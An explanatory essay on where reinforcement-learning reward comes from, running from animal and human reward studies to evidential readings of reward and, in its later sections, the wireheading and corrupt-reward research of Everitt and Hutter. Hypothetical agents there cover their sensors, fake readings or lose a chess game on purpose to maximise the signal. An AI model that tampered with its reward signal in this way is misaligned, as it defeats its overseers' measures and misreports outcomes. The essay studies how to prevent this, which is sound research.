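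Rats don't always adjust so quickly. *On the origin of the reward function* (Rigoli, 2025) describes rats that learned to press a lever for food while hungry. Some then ate until they were full, but when the lever delivered nothing, they still pressed it as often as the hungry rats did. They stopped only after receiving the food while full. Approaching a lever and pressing it may depend on different kinds of learning, which would explain the difference.

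### Liking as an early estimate

An animal can't wait for digestion before it learns whether a drink was worth having. Keramati and Gutkin propose that it computes reward from an estimate of $K$ based on taste and smell, while the actual $K$ changes its body. They use this to explain an older experiment in which thirsty animals had learned to peck a green key for water. The green key then stopped working, and a yellow key delivered water to the mouth in one group and directly to the stomach in the other. Only the group that received water by mouth learned to peck the yellow key. In related tests, the animals stopped responding after the same total amount of water, whether it went to the mouth or the stomach.

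So the reward signal can misrepresent the need it is supposed to track. Saccharin, for example, tastes as if it contains energy but has no calories. The proof that reward-seeking keeps the body stable holds only if the estimates are right on average. This constructed reward depends on an inference about something hidden, which brings it close to the evidential reading.

Dayan (2022), in *"Liking" as an early and editable draft of long-run affective value*, explains how an animal could correct such an estimate. Berridge and other researchers distinguish "liking", the immediate pleasure of a food, from "wanting", its power to motivate behaviour. Dayan proposes that liking is a quick guess at the food's long-run worth, and that later signals from the gut determine wanting. Formally, liking is the kind of hint that Ng, Harada and Russell devised, so it speeds up learning without changing the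 final values.

Dayan simulated three flavours:

- One was not sweet but had a nutritional value of 2. The agent learned its worth slowly, but ended up valuing it most.
- One was very sweet but had no nutritional value. It became attractive very quickly, then its value fell to 0.
- One was moderately sweet and had a matching nutritional value of 1. The agent learned its worth quickly and had nothing to correct.

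These results are predictions, since Dayan knew of no experiment that had tested all three. Other experiments separate taste from digestion by delivering a different substance to an animal's stomach than the one it licks. They suggest that signals from the gut drive long-run consumption. This is compatible with the result for the two keys if taste provides fast reward and gut signals correct it more slowly.

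Dayan also suggests that there may be no external reward. Evolution could have given animals an estimate of something like their expected lifetime, and changes in that estimate would act as reward.

### Goals that change what counts as reward

Human learners also construct reward from their goals. *Intrinsic rewards explain context-sensitive valuation in reinforcement learning* (Molinaro and Collins, 2023) reanalyses an experiment in which people learned about symbols in pairs. In one pair, the worse symbol gave 10 points a quarter of the time, for an average of 2.5. In another, the better symbol gave 1 point three quarters of the time, for an average of 0.75. When people later chose between these two symbols, they picked the one averaging 2.5 points only 42% of the time.

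One explanation, *range adaptation*, is that people rescale each outcome between the lowest and highest in its context, so that 10 out of 10 feels like 1 out of 1. Molinaro and Collins propose instead that people reward themselves for reaching a goal, in this case choosing the best available option:

$$\text{reward} = \omega \times \text{goal reached (1 or 0)} + (1 - \omega) \times \text{points}$$

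The weight $\omega$ sets how much the goal counts. If $\omega$ is 0.5 and the choice earns 0.5 points on a scale from 0 to 1, the reward is 0.75 when the choice was the best available and 0.25 when it wasn't.

They compared the models on three published datasets with 935 participants in total, and then ran their own experiment. The table gives each model's estimated share of participants. Other models account for the rest.

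| Data | Participants | Goal model | Range adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gains of different sizes | 800 | 0.34 | 0.19 |
| Gains and losses of different sizes | 60 | 0.45 | 0.52 |
| Gains and losses, with and without schizophrenia | 75 | 0.50 | 0.39 |
| New experiment | 50 | 0.83 | 0.09 |

The older data don't distinguish the models well, and the second dataset slightly favours range adaptation. Molinaro and Collins designed the new experiment to tell the models apart. It used two sets of three symbols, with average payoffs of 14, 50 and 86 in each set. The middle symbol often appeared with only the worst one in the first set, and with only the best one in the second. The two middle symbols had the same average payoff and came from sets with the same range, but people chose the first over the second 76% of the time. They also rated the first's value at about 56 out of 100, compared with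 39 for the second.

This is good evidence for the goal model, and a second sample gave the same result. Range adaptation could explain the preference if people treated every pair as a separate context. Molinaro and Collins discouraged this in a control study by leaving the unavailable symbol and its payoff on the screen, and the preference remained. But they assumed what the participants' goal was instead of measuring it.

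Frömer, Dean Wolf and Shenhav (2019), in *Goal congruency dominates reward value in accounting for behavioral and neural correlates*, changed the goal directly by asking people to identify either the best or the worst option. Choices and brain activity depended more on how well an option fit the current goal than on its expected reward, although the brain also carried separate signals of expected reward. Molinaro and Collins also cite an experiment by McDougle and colleagues in which even an abstract goal that people had encoded only once could acquire value and contribute to the brain's learning signals.

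The results show that a goal can be an input to the reward function. They give less support to the stronger view that the learner chooses its reward, because experimenters set the task in each case. Testing that view would require letting people adopt and drop their own goals.

### How the reward function itself changes

Rigoli asks how something neutral becomes valuable for its own sake. In one experiment, rats saw a cue before they received sugar water. The experimenters then devalued the sugar water by pairing it with a chemical that made the rats sick, but the rats still pressed a lever to see the cue. If they had wanted the cue only as a means to the sugar, they should have stopped. Rigoli concludes that the cue had entered their reward function, and suggests that this saves effort because an animal can pursue a useful cue without working out everything that might follow from it.

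People may also acquire rewards by watching others. In a study of children aged three to five, receiving a plastic disc for correct answers did not improve their performance until after they had watched other children receive discs. Rigoli considers this and similar studies the best evidence that people adopt incentives they see others pursue. But the children may have wanted to be like the others, which would make the disc a means to a social reward. Rigoli also notes that nobody has shown how an abstract idea, such as respect for tradition, could become a reward in this way.

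### Innate signals or acquired goals

Juechems and Summerfield argue in *Where does value come from?* that the taste of an apple and the warmth of an embrace are observations, so value must be "inferred by the agent, not conferred by the world". They call this the reward paradox. The evidence on how animals resolve it can be read in two ways.

On the innate-signal reading, evolution built mechanisms that turn certain sensations into reward, and all other motives derive from these. The main objection is that this reduces every motive to primary reinforcers such as food, warmth and the absence of pain, but people also work hard to solve puzzles and climb mountains, and even a hungry vegetarian, if committed, may place little value on a hamburger. Singh and colleagues' results weaken the objection, since evolution could also have made exploration and play rewarding in themselves. But an innate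 taste for exploration doesn't explain why one person wants to become a lawyer and another a vegetarian.

On the acquired-goal reading, people learn new setpoints for things like money, status and moral worth, and find progress towards them rewarding. Juechems and Summerfield describe a student who decides to become a lawyer and then studies, applies to law school and turns down invitations, because each step brings the goal closer. They also cite taxi drivers who go home once they have earned a fixed amount, even when fares are plentiful. They accept that goals can't explain everything, since people also buy shoes on impulse or eat dessert when full.

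This reading must explain where goals come from. If the student chose law because it promised the most reward, a standard of reward must have existed before that choice. Otherwise, the theory needs another explanation for the choice. It must also explain why the student can't get easy reward by switching to a goal already achieved. Measuring progress against the same goal before and after each step would prevent this, but it would not explain the original choice.

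Rigoli's account makes the two readings compatible. The rats' cue became rewarding through an innate reward, sugar, but it stayed rewarding after the sugar had lost its value. A motive can therefore begin with a primary reinforcer without remaining a desire for it. Whether the same process explains human motives, such as wanting a career in law, is an open question.

### From brains to machines

Animals show that reinforcement learning can work without the outside world supplying a reward number, but they aren't evidence of where a particular machine's reward comes from. Anyone with access to the household robot's program can read the rule "10 minus the reading". Researchers have to infer a person's reward function from choices and brain activity, and rival models often fit the data about equally well.

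Some of the neural evidence is also limited. Millidge and colleagues predict that different dopamine neurons favour different kinds of reward, and they found such a pattern in 19 neurons from one monkey. Pober (2025) notes in *The Revised Reward Theory of Desire* that researchers still dispute which brain circuits compute reward.

Even a complete map of those circuits might not be enough to determine what an agent wants. The philosophers Arpaly and Schroeder hold that desiring something means having a reward system that treats it as a reward when it arrives. Pober argues that desire lies instead in the system's prediction of reward. In Pober's example, Homer buys a chocolate bar he loved as a child, and his mouth waters, but he finds it too sweet. Homer wanted that bar according to Pober's theory, but not according to Arpaly and Schroeder's. Both theories can be compatible with the same learning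 equations, so we can't use the equations alone to choose between them, either for Homer or for a robot.

Singh and colleagues' result about limited learners applies more directly to machines, because the bird they studied was simulated. A robot that can't remember which rooms it has checked might clean more if its owner also rewarded it for entering rooms it hadn't visited recently, even though the owner only wants the dust removed.

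## Reward as evidence about what the agent values

An animal that judges food by its taste can receive a large reward for saccharin, which gives it no energy. The animal has achieved its goal if the goal was the reward itself, but not if it was the nourishment that the reward usually indicates. The same distinction applies to any learner whose reward signal can be wrong.

### Two readings of the signal

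On the *constitutive reading*, the reward signal is what the agent aims at. Nothing lies behind the number for it to be right or wrong about. On the *evidential reading*, the agent aims at a latent objective, and the signal only informs the agent about it. If $u_{t+1}$ is the amount of the latent objective that the agent achieves at a step, and $R_{t+1}$ is the signal it receives, the two readings give it different quantities to maximise:

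$$\text{constitutive: } \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t R_{t+1}\Big] \qquad \text{evidential: } \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t u_{t+1}\Big]$$

The forum user paul dfr, who suggested these names, thinks the textbook uses the constitutive reading. On the evidential reading, the textbook's setting is a special case where the reward signal always equals the latent objective and the agent knows this.

The two readings often lead to the same behaviour. Suppose the household robot's dust sensor is noisy, but its errors average zero whatever the robot does. The expected totals are equal, so the same policy is best under both readings. The readings lead to different behaviour when an action changes the signal without changing the objective, as dropping the cloth does. They also do so when no signal arrives, or when the agent learns about its objective in some other way.

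### Learning what one wants

People often say that they were wrong about what they wanted. They look forward to something and find it dull, or they decide that an old ambition was only what others expected of them. In 2024 the AI alignment researchers John Wentworth and David Lorell argued that we should take such remarks at face value, and that people have beliefs about their own values and revise those beliefs in response to evidence. A simple reinforcement learner can change its behaviour without having any such beliefs.

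Wentworth and Lorell propose that reward is evidence about a person's values, which would solve two puzzles at once. The first is where such evidence could come from, since facts about the outside world don't seem to settle what a person should want. The second is what role reward plays in the brain, which has some kind of reward signal that shapes what people pursue but isn't the same thing as their values.

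The main example is a person who eats escamoles, a Mexican dish, for the first time. The taste is pleasant, so the person's estimate of the dish's value rises. Then someone mentions that escamoles are ant larvae, and disgust lowers the estimate. Someone else says they are very healthy. This produces no pleasure or disgust, but the person already values health, so the estimate rises again. Finally, the person considers whether the disgust reflects their values or a built-in aversion to putting insects in the mouth. Because they know they have this aversion, they treat the disgust as weaker evidence about their values and partly reverse the earlier drop.

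Statisticians call this last step *explaining away*. Suppose the person treats the two causes as independent, gives each a chance of 1/2, and knows that either would certainly produce disgust. Feeling disgust raises the chance that the dish conflicts with their values from 1/2 to 2/3. Confirming the aversion brings the chance back to 1/2, because the aversion would have produced the disgust anyway. If the aversion produced disgust only some of the time, the disgust would still be some evidence that the dish conflicts with their values.

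If the proposal is right, knowing where a feeling came from should change how much a person learns from it, which can be tested. Wentworth and Lorell offer weaker evidence than such a test would, mostly examples of how people talk. Someone whose desires had simply shifted might also say "I thought I wanted that".

### Whether there is anything to learn about

Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, accepts that desires shift as people learn and think, but sees no reason to suppose that they converge on anything. Saying that someone is learning *about* their values implies that their beliefs are approaching some fact about what those values are, and Byrnes doubts that there is such a fact.

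Wentworth and Lorell argue in *Values Are Real Like Harry Potter* that a person has values to the extent that one consistent set of valuations gives a short description of the reward signals in that person's brain. They compare values to an invented object in a computer-generated video. The object doesn't exist anywhere, but a viewer can still discover a scratch on it and predict that the scratch will be there later. Treating the images as views of a single object makes them much easier to predict and allows a shorter description of them. Wentworth and Lorell accept that their claim about values is empirical and could be false.

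The analogy also gives them a way to separate three kinds of change:

- If the object on the screen turns into a different one and stays that way, the object has changed. Ageing and pregnancy can change a person's rewards for years, and Wentworth and Lorell count this as a change in values.
- If the viewer notices a patch that was there all along, only the viewer's beliefs have changed. A person who expected to enjoy power may find that they can't bear to hurt others to get it, and realise that this was always true of them.
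- If half the screen turns blue, the television is probably broken. A drug rush is a well-known way to disturb the reward signal, so a person can dismiss it as a fault.

A critic in the discussion of the post objects to how it treats drugs. Some people who take a drug say that they love it, not that it has disturbed their reward signal. According to the critic, the difference is whether the person finds the thought of taking the drug attractive, and calling the rush unreliable only describes that attitude. Similarly, someone whose allergy pill makes them sleepy may start by blaming the pill and end by saying that they just want to go to bed. The objection is serious because "this person values the drug" may describe the signals as briefly as "the drug is interfering with this person's rewards".

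Another commenter gives the example of rats that approach a salt lever once they lack salt. Their reward for salt has changed, but it seems more natural to say that they valued a stable body all along. Wentworth and Lorell answer that the shorter description is preferable. Their account therefore gives Byrnes a fact of the matter, though a less substantial one than talk of discovering one's true values might suggest.

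An agent may also have more than one set of values. *AI Alignment and Human Reward* notes that people learn values through several systems in the brain. If those systems use different reward functions, a person has no single reward function.

### Values outside the reward signal

Some of a person's values may not show up in reward. *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities* (Aronowitz, 2024) describes Masha, an atheist who grew up in a religious Jewish household. Masha no longer believes or feels that it matters whether she mixes meat and dairy. But when she plans lunch, she still asks herself "meat or dairy?", which can lead to a different meal than asking "spicy or not?" would.

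In reinforcement learning terms, the question Masha asks is part of her *state space*, the situations and options into which she divides the world before she assigns value to any of them. Aronowitz argues that this division is part of what a person values. If so, Masha is ambivalent about her former religion, and her old habits of thought are more than an outdated picture of the world. She could become consistent by changing either her habits or her stated values.

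The argument depends on people's state spaces containing information their current rewards can't supply. Aronowitz cites an experiment in which French and German speakers watched videos and pressed a key whenever a new event began. The French speakers were more likely to press it when something changed direction, which matches how French uses verbs of motion. This shows that language can affect how people divide up events, but not that the divisions are values. Aronowitz knows of no experiment on whether a person's former values survive in this way, so Masha's case relies on general findings about how slowly memories update.

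Even if the divisions are only habits, they limit what an agent can learn from reward. If the household robot's state space has a single entry for "reading 0", the robot can't assign different values to a clean room and a covered sensor, however much evidence it receives.

### A hidden target

The philosopher de Font-Reaulx (2026) develops the evidential reading into a formal model in *Evidentialism about Reward*. The model starts from the fact that reward in standard reinforcement learning both updates the learner's estimates and is what the learner tries to maximise.

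In people, innate signals are simple enough to update estimates, but if they were also the target, the best possible life would consist of pressing a button that triggered them. Acquired goals are more plausible targets, but they are too sophisticated to update estimates as the simple signal from calories does. De Font-Reaulx therefore proposes that innate reward signals update the estimates and provide evidence about the target, a hidden quantity called *basic value*.

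A reward signal informs an estimate of value much as a visual signal informs an estimate of distance. When light from an object reaches the retina, the brain uses the resulting signal to estimate how far away the object is. The estimate is about the object, not the retina. Likewise, a reward signal is evidence for an estimate of value, not the thing being estimated. Other information can change the estimate too. A person who wants a doughnut may want it less after reading that it contains 600 calories, even before tasting it.

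De Font-Reaulx defines basic value by its role in the mind, as a quantity that drives motivation in proportion to its size, and denies that it is an objective standard of what is good. In de Font-Reaulx's example, Kurt tries to maximise holiness, and his estimates of holiness can explain everything he does even if nothing in the world is holy. But we can call a signal misleading only if there is something it misleads Kurt about, and de Font-Reaulx leaves open whether anything in the world makes such estimates accurate. Wentworth and Lorell's account could provide a standard of accuracy, since it ties the accuracy of a person's estimates to the overall pattern of their rewards.

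Formally, a hidden parameter $\theta$ determines the basic value $u_\theta(s, a, s')$ of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and arriving in state $s'$. The agent never sees the true parameter, $\theta^*$. After each step it receives an observation $o$, which may be an ordinary reward signal, with a probability that depends on $\theta$. It then updates its belief $b(\theta)$ by Bayes' rule:

$$b_{t+1}(\theta) \propto P(o_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}, \theta)\; b_t(\theta)$$

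Each hypothesis gains weight in proportion to how well it predicted the observation. The agent estimates a state's value by averaging over the hypotheses. If its model of the signal is right and the evidence isn't systematically misleading, its belief concentrates on $\theta^*$.

A small example shows how this works. A diner is about to taste an unfamiliar dish. The diner's belief about the dish's basic value is a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The reward signal from tasting it equals the basic value plus random noise with mean 0 and variance 1, and the signal turns out to be 2. For normal distributions, Bayes' rule weights each source of information by one over its variance:

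$$\text{new variance} = \frac{1}{1/1 + 1/1} = 0.5 \qquad \text{new mean} = 0.5 \times \left(\frac{0}{1} + \frac{2}{1}\right) = 1$$

The estimate rises only halfway to the signal, because the diner trusts the signal and the earlier belief equally. Then the diner learns that the cook used an additive that makes any dish produce a signal of 2. The signal therefore carried no information about this dish, and the estimate returns to 0 with a variance of 1. If the diner only suspects the additive, and after tasting thinks there is an even chance that the cook used it, the estimate is 0.5, halfway between 0 and 1.

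A temporal-difference learner with a starting estimate of 0 and a step size of 0.5 would also move to 1 after the first taste. But it stores only the new estimate, so information about the additive would not change that estimate. To undo an update, an agent has to remember which signals its estimate depends on and have some idea of what produced them.

### When ordinary learning is enough

An agent doesn't always need Bayes' rule to learn about a hidden target. De Font-Reaulx gives a condition under which the standard temporal-difference update works when the agent simply treats the signal as its reward:

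$$\mathbb{E}[R_{t+1} \mid s, a, s'] = u_{\theta^*}(s, a, s')$$

The signal must be right on average for every transition. If the robot's true score for a step is 4 and its noisy sensor gives 3 or 5 with equal chance, the errors average out over many steps. The estimates then converge to the true values of the latent objective, provided that the learner keeps a separate estimate for each state and meets the usual convergence requirements.

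The condition fails if the errors always point the same way. In de Font-Reaulx's example, the latent objective is healthy eating but the signal responds to sugar. Suppose a pastry has a basic value of −1 and produces a signal of 3, while a bowl of lentils has a basic value of 2 and produces a signal of 1. The agent will prefer the pastry however many meals it eats. An agent that uses Bayes' rule but wrongly assumes the signal is right on average will make the same mistake, with growing confidence. It needs to know about the bias or have a second source of evidence, like the gut signals in Dayan's simulations.

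The condition must also hold for every action the agent might take. The household robot's signal is right whenever the robot tidies and wrong only when the robot covers the sensor, but that single error is enough to make covering the sensor look like the best policy.

### Byrnes's challenge

Byrnes has a more basic objection to distinguishing the two readings. For Byrnes, a reward function is whatever a programmer puts in the reward slot of a reinforcement learning algorithm, and how the trained agent relates to it, if at all, is a technical question whose answer depends on the algorithm. Byrnes therefore asked for an example of an algorithm that fits each reading.

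In reply, paul dfr named temporal-difference learning as a constitutive case, because its values are updated by the same number they predict. An evidential algorithm would maximise a hidden quantity and treat the number as a noisy observation of it. paul dfr offered no well-known algorithm that fits this description exactly, but suggested adapting existing Bayesian methods and also mentioned cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which the hidden quantity is a person's reward function.

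In *Reward Function Design*, Byrnes also gives another explanation for behaviour that seems to support the evidential reading. The example is people who refuse to try a highly addictive drug. Their innate reward function would score the drug highly, but they plan with their learned value function, which scores it badly. Some people go further and change their own rewards to match, as when an alcoholic takes disulfiram, a medicine that makes drinking unpleasant. On the evidential reading, people instead refuse the drug because they know its reward would be misleading.

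The two explanations differ over what should happen after someone takes the drug. On Byrnes's account, the reward raises the drug's learned value. An agent that treated reward purely as evidence would discount this reward, knowing that the drug caused it. People can become addicted even when they know why a drug feels good, which suggests that at least part of the brain learns from reward regardless of its cause. The person who reconsiders the ant larvae may be using a different part of the brain.

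### Learning from rewards that are sometimes missing

Computer scientists have built algorithms that come close to what Byrnes asked for. These algorithms need strong assumptions because, as *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* points out, the problem is in general unlearnable when reward depends on a state the agent can't perceive, even without traps that make mistakes permanent.

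One approach is the *monitored decision process*, which separates the reward the environment assigns from what the agent sees. At each step, a *monitor* either shows the agent the environment's reward or shows nothing. The monitor can have its own states and actions, such as a button that turns it on, and its own rewards, which can be negative. The agent's task is to maximise the discounted sum of the environment's and the monitor's rewards, including those the agent never sees. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a human supervisor who provides the rewards and then leaves the room. The agent stops seeing rewards, but its task is still to maximise them.

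*Exploration With Partially Observable Rewards* (Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling, 2024) illustrates the difficulty with a corridor that has a small coin at the left end, near the agent, and a large coin at the right end. The agent sees what a coin is worth only if it has first pushed a button, and it is penalized for pushing it. The best policy is to take the large coin without pushing the button, since the coin counts even if the agent doesn't see its reward.

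A common way to explore is to assume that anything untried is excellent until experience shows otherwise. That method fails here because the agent takes the nearby small coin, doesn't see the reward, and so has no reason to lower its high expectations. It then keeps taking the same coin forever. To learn the best policy, the agent must first push the button, which it knows is not part of that policy. Parisi and colleagues solve this by making the agent regularly seek out the state-action pair it has tried least.

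*Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (Mohammedalamen and Bowling, 2025) tests how different ways of treating missing rewards affect a learner. A simulated robot receives a reward of 1 for watering a dry plant and −1 for watering a wet one. It can ask to see its reward, but it loses 0.2 for each step on which it asks.

| How the robot treats a reward it doesn't see | What it learns to do |
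|---|---|
| Counts it as 0 | Asks to see its reward all the time |
| Skips the step when learning | Asks whenever it waters a plant |
| Predicts it from rewards it has seen | Waters properly and stops asking |

The robot that counts unseen rewards as 0 behaves much as the constitutive reading suggests. Watering a dry plant is worth 0.8 to it if it pays to see the reward and 0 if it doesn't, so it keeps paying. The robot that predicts missing rewards pays only while it still has something to learn.

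Prediction also lets a robot work where it never sees any reward. In another experiment, the robot saw its rewards only in the left half of a room, but it learned to water the plants in the right half almost as well. Strictly, this problem has no solution, because the robot's experience is also compatible with a rule against watering anything on the right. The robot succeeded because the same rule happened to apply on both sides. When Mohammedalamen and Bowling added cacti to the right half, with an unseen penalty for watering them, the robot watered them about as often as the other plants.

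A more cautious method reduced errors of this kind. The researchers trained 500 reward models and chose policies that did well according to the more pessimistic ones. In a room where the robot had learned about cacti but also met new kinds of plant, an ordinary policy watered one new kind about four times per episode. The cautious policies watered it about a fifth as often while still watering familiar plants. Kazemipour and colleagues go further and assume the worst about any reward the agent can never see. If one path leads to gold and another to an outcome that always stays hidden, their agent takes the gold, even if the hidden outcome is a greater treasure.

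These methods assume a *truthful monitor*, which may hide a reward but never shows a false one, so any signal that arrives is perfect evidence. A cloth that made the household robot's sensor go blank would fit this model, but a cloth that makes it read 0 does not.

### Learning what the feedback means

*Interaction-Grounded Learning* (Xie, Langford and colleagues, 2021) describes a setting that gives the learner no reward signal. For example, a smart speaker might have to learn how a particular user expresses approval or annoyance. The learner observes a context, takes an action, and receives feedback such as a sound or a gesture. A hidden reward of 1 or 0 records whether the action was right, but nobody tells the learner which feedback means 1.

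The learner has to find a policy $\pi$ and a *decoder* $\psi$, which turns feedback into a score between 0 and 1. It can't simply look for the pair with the highest score, because a decoder that always gives 1 would win. Xie and colleagues instead have it maximise the difference between the policy's score and that of random actions. They show that

$$V(\pi, \psi) - V(\pi_{\text{random}}, \psi) = [V(\pi) - V(\pi_{\text{random}})] \times \Delta\psi$$

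where $V(\pi)$ is the policy's true average reward, $V(\pi, \psi)$ is its average decoded score, and $\Delta\psi$ is how much higher the decoder scores feedback to right actions than feedback to wrong ones. A decoder that always gives 1 has a $\Delta\psi$ of 0, so it gains nothing.

The method depends on three assumptions:

- The feedback contains information about the hidden reward.
- Once the hidden reward is fixed, the feedback doesn't depend on the context or the action.
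- Random actions are usually wrong.

The last assumption rules out a reversed solution, in which both factors on the right are negative because the learner has found the worst policy and a decoder that decodes approval as annoyance. If one of ten possible actions is right, random choice succeeds a tenth of the time. The correct solution then scores (1 − 0.1) × 1 = 0.9 and the reversed one scores (0 − 0.1) × (−1) = 0.1, so the learner can tell them apart. With only two actions, the learner can't do this because both solutions score 0.5.

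Xie and colleagues tested the method on handwritten digits. The learner saw a digit and guessed what it was. It then received a picture of a handwritten 1 if the guess was right or a 0 if it was wrong. It had to use 60,000 random guesses to work out which picture meant success.

| What the learner received | Average accuracy over 16 trials |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 90.6% |
| A visible reward for its guess | 85.6% |
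| Only a picture, with no stated meaning | 82.2% |

Hiding the reward lowered performance by about three percentage points, less than the typical variation between trials. The task was easy in one respect, since the feedback formed two distinct groups of pictures that the learner could have sorted without acting. But Xie and colleagues prove that sorting isn't enough in general. Suppose one digit means success and the other nine mean failure. If the learner guesses at random, every digit appears a tenth of the time, whichever one means success. The learner can identify the success digit only by checking which guesses lead to which pictures.

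This answers part of Byrnes's challenge, because the algorithm maximises a hidden reward and must also infer what its evidence means. The second assumption is the most restrictive. A user's "great" may mean the same thing whatever the speaker has just done, but brain signals, another proposed use, also depend on what came before. The household robot breaks the assumption when it covers its sensor, because the reading then depends on the cloth as well as the state of the room.

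### The claim about tampering

De Font-Reaulx argues that the evidential reading matters for AI safety because a rational agent that treats reward as evidence would not wirehead. Setting its own reward signal would mean deliberately producing misleading evidence about its own target. The agent could discount a signal it had manufactured, just as people can discount an optical illusion once they know its source. Wentworth and Lorell also hold that treating reward as evidence about values lets people avoid wireheading. Paul dfr adds that an agent unsure whether its signal is accurate would hesitate before taking irreversible actions, because later evidence might show it was wrong about what was valuable.

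By this claim, the household robot would not cover its sensor with the cloth. Covering it would bring the reading to 0, but the robot would know why and would learn nothing about the room from the reading.

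## Whether inferring reward removes the motive to tamper with it

That conclusion requires the robot to do more than treat the signal as evidence. It must also know how the cloth affects the reading and use that knowledge when it plans. De Font-Reaulx's claim holds for a robot that meets these conditions, but a robot that assumes every signal is accurate has as much reason to use the cloth as one that simply seeks reward.

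### Three robots and a cloth

Suppose the robot makes a single choice and then receives a signal of 1 if the sensor reports a clean room and 0 if it doesn't. Tidying cleans the room with probability 0.8, and the sensor correctly reports the result. Covering the sensor leaves the dust in place and always produces a 1.

The robot gives a 0.9 chance that its owner wants a clean room, and a 0.1 chance that the owner only wants a good reading, perhaps to show an inspector. Tidying satisfies the owner with probability 0.8 in either case. Covering satisfies only an owner who wants a good reading, so its probability of success is 0.1.

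What the robot does depends on its *error model*, its assumption about how the signal can depart from the latent objective.

| Robot | Value of tidying | Value of covering | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumes the signal is always right | 0.8 | 1 | Covers |
| Knows that the cloth always produces a 1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | Tidies |
| May not take actions that distort its evidence | 0.8 | Not allowed | Tidies |

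The robot in the top row is a naive inferrer. It predicts that if it covers the sensor, it will receive a 1 and then conclude that the owner wanted a good reading all along. Judged by that later conclusion, covering the sensor is a complete success. The robot in the middle row knows that it would receive the 1 whatever the owner wanted, so it expects to learn nothing from the 1 and its estimate stays at 0.1.

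Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, prove that the naive robot's mistake is general. In their model, an action $a$ leads to a state $s$, which produces a signal $r$. The agent has two sets of beliefs. $B$ predicts the states and signals that will follow each action. $C(u)$ is the probability that $u$ is the true utility function, where $u(s)$ is the score that $u$ gives to state $s$. After seeing the signal, the agent discards every candidate that would have scored the state differently and rescales the rest to get $C(u \mid s, r)$. The value of an action is

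$$V(a) = \sum_s B(s \mid a) \sum_r B(r \mid s) \sum_u u(s)\,C(u \mid s, r)$$

This looks like the evidential reading, because the agent is maximising the utility of the state and uses the signal only to learn what that utility is. But every candidate that survives the signal $r$ gives the state a score of exactly $r$. The sum over $u$ therefore equals $r$, and the formula reduces to

$$V(a) = \sum_s B(s \mid a) \sum_r r\,B(r \mid s)$$

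which is the expected reward. The agent has the same value function as an ordinary reward maximiser, and so the same motive to tamper.

Everitt and Hutter show how strange the result can be with a chess program that can alter its own sensor. The program assigns a probability of 2/3 to a utility function that scores a loss at −1 and 1/3 to one that scores a loss at +1. It can either lose or reach a neutral position, which both functions score at 0. It loses on purpose and sets its sensor to read 1, and seeing that reading makes it certain that losing was the goal.

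### The consistency constraint

Their remedy is to limit which actions the agent may consider. For every state that an action might lead to, the signal the agent predicts must have the same probabilities as its beliefs about utility imply:

$$B(r \mid s) = C(r \mid s)$$

Here $C(r \mid s)$ is the total probability of the utility functions that score $s$ at $r$. If the robot covers the sensor in a dusty room, it predicts a 1 with certainty, but it gives a probability of only 0.1 to a utility function that scores that room at 1. The two sides of the constraint are then 1 and 0.1, so the constraint rules out covering the sensor. It allows tidying, because both of the robot's hypotheses score a clean room with a good reading at 1 and a dusty room with a bad reading at 0, which matches the uncovered sensor's output.

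The proof that this removes the motive takes two steps. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior belief $C(u)$ by $C(r \mid s, u)$, which is 1 if $u$ scores $s$ at $r$ and 0 otherwise, and divides the result by $C(r \mid s)$. To find the belief it expects to hold afterwards, the agent averages over the possible signals, weighting each by $B(r \mid s)$. Under the constraint, this weight cancels the divisor, which leaves

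$$C(u) \sum_r C(r \mid s, u) = C(u)$$

because each utility function gives the state exactly one score. No permitted action therefore shifts the agent's beliefs in a direction it can predict. Substituting this into the value function gives

$$V(a) = \sum_{s,u} B(s \mid a)\,C(u)\,u(s)$$

and the signal has disappeared. The agent still learns, since a particular signal can change its beliefs a great deal. Everitt and Hutter compare this to looking for milk in a fridge. Deciding to look should not change what you believe about the milk, but seeing the milk should. Tampering is like looking in the fridge while holding a picture of milk in front of your eyes.

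They also tested the idea in a toy model whose 20 states combined five situations with four sensor conditions: accurate, reversed, stuck at −3 and stuck at 3. A reward maximiser always chose a state in which the sensor was stuck at 3. Under most settings, the constrained agent could choose only states in which the sensor was accurate.

The constraint doesn't rule out every distortion. Suppose the robot thought a state equally likely to deserve a 1 or a 0, and could rewire the sensor to swap the two. It would predict each signal with probability 1/2 before and after the rewiring, so the constraint would allow it, even though the robot would then learn the opposite of the truth from each signal. Everitt and Hutter accept that the constraint allows some distortions, but they rely on the agent having no incentive to choose one and assume that sensors rarely get rewired by accident.

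A harder problem is giving the agent two sets of beliefs that agree wherever the sensor is accurate, as the theorem assumes. One method takes the agent's predictions about reward in a few states where the designer is sure that the sensor works, and solves linear equations for the probabilities of the utility functions. Two such states were enough in the toy model, which had ten candidate functions and seven possible rewards, but nobody knows how well this works when the true function isn't among the candidates. The other method requires the designer to specify how the signal differs from the true reward in every state. Everitt and Hutter point out that a designer who could do that would hardly need the constraint, because the agent could then maximise the true reward directly, as the robot in the middle row of the table does.

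The model also covers only one action and one signal. Over a longer task, an agent that always scored the future by its present beliefs would have a reason to avoid learning, since learning would lead it to pursue something else later. To prevent this, Everitt and Hutter designed their value function to use the beliefs the agent will have after the signal, but they left the proof for longer tasks to future work.

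### Corrupt rewards

Even an agent with no motive to tamper may end up in a state where the signal is wrong. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, study this with the *corrupt-reward decision process*. It is a Markov decision process in which each state $s$ has a true reward $\dot R(s)$ between 0 and 1 and a corruption function $C_s$, which turns the true reward into the one the agent observes:

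$$\hat R(s) = C_s(\dot R(s))$$

In most states the function leaves the reward unchanged. In one example, a household robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, so it observes a reward of 1 there whatever the true reward is. Failure is measured by *regret*, the true reward that the agent misses compared with a policy chosen with full knowledge of the world from the start.

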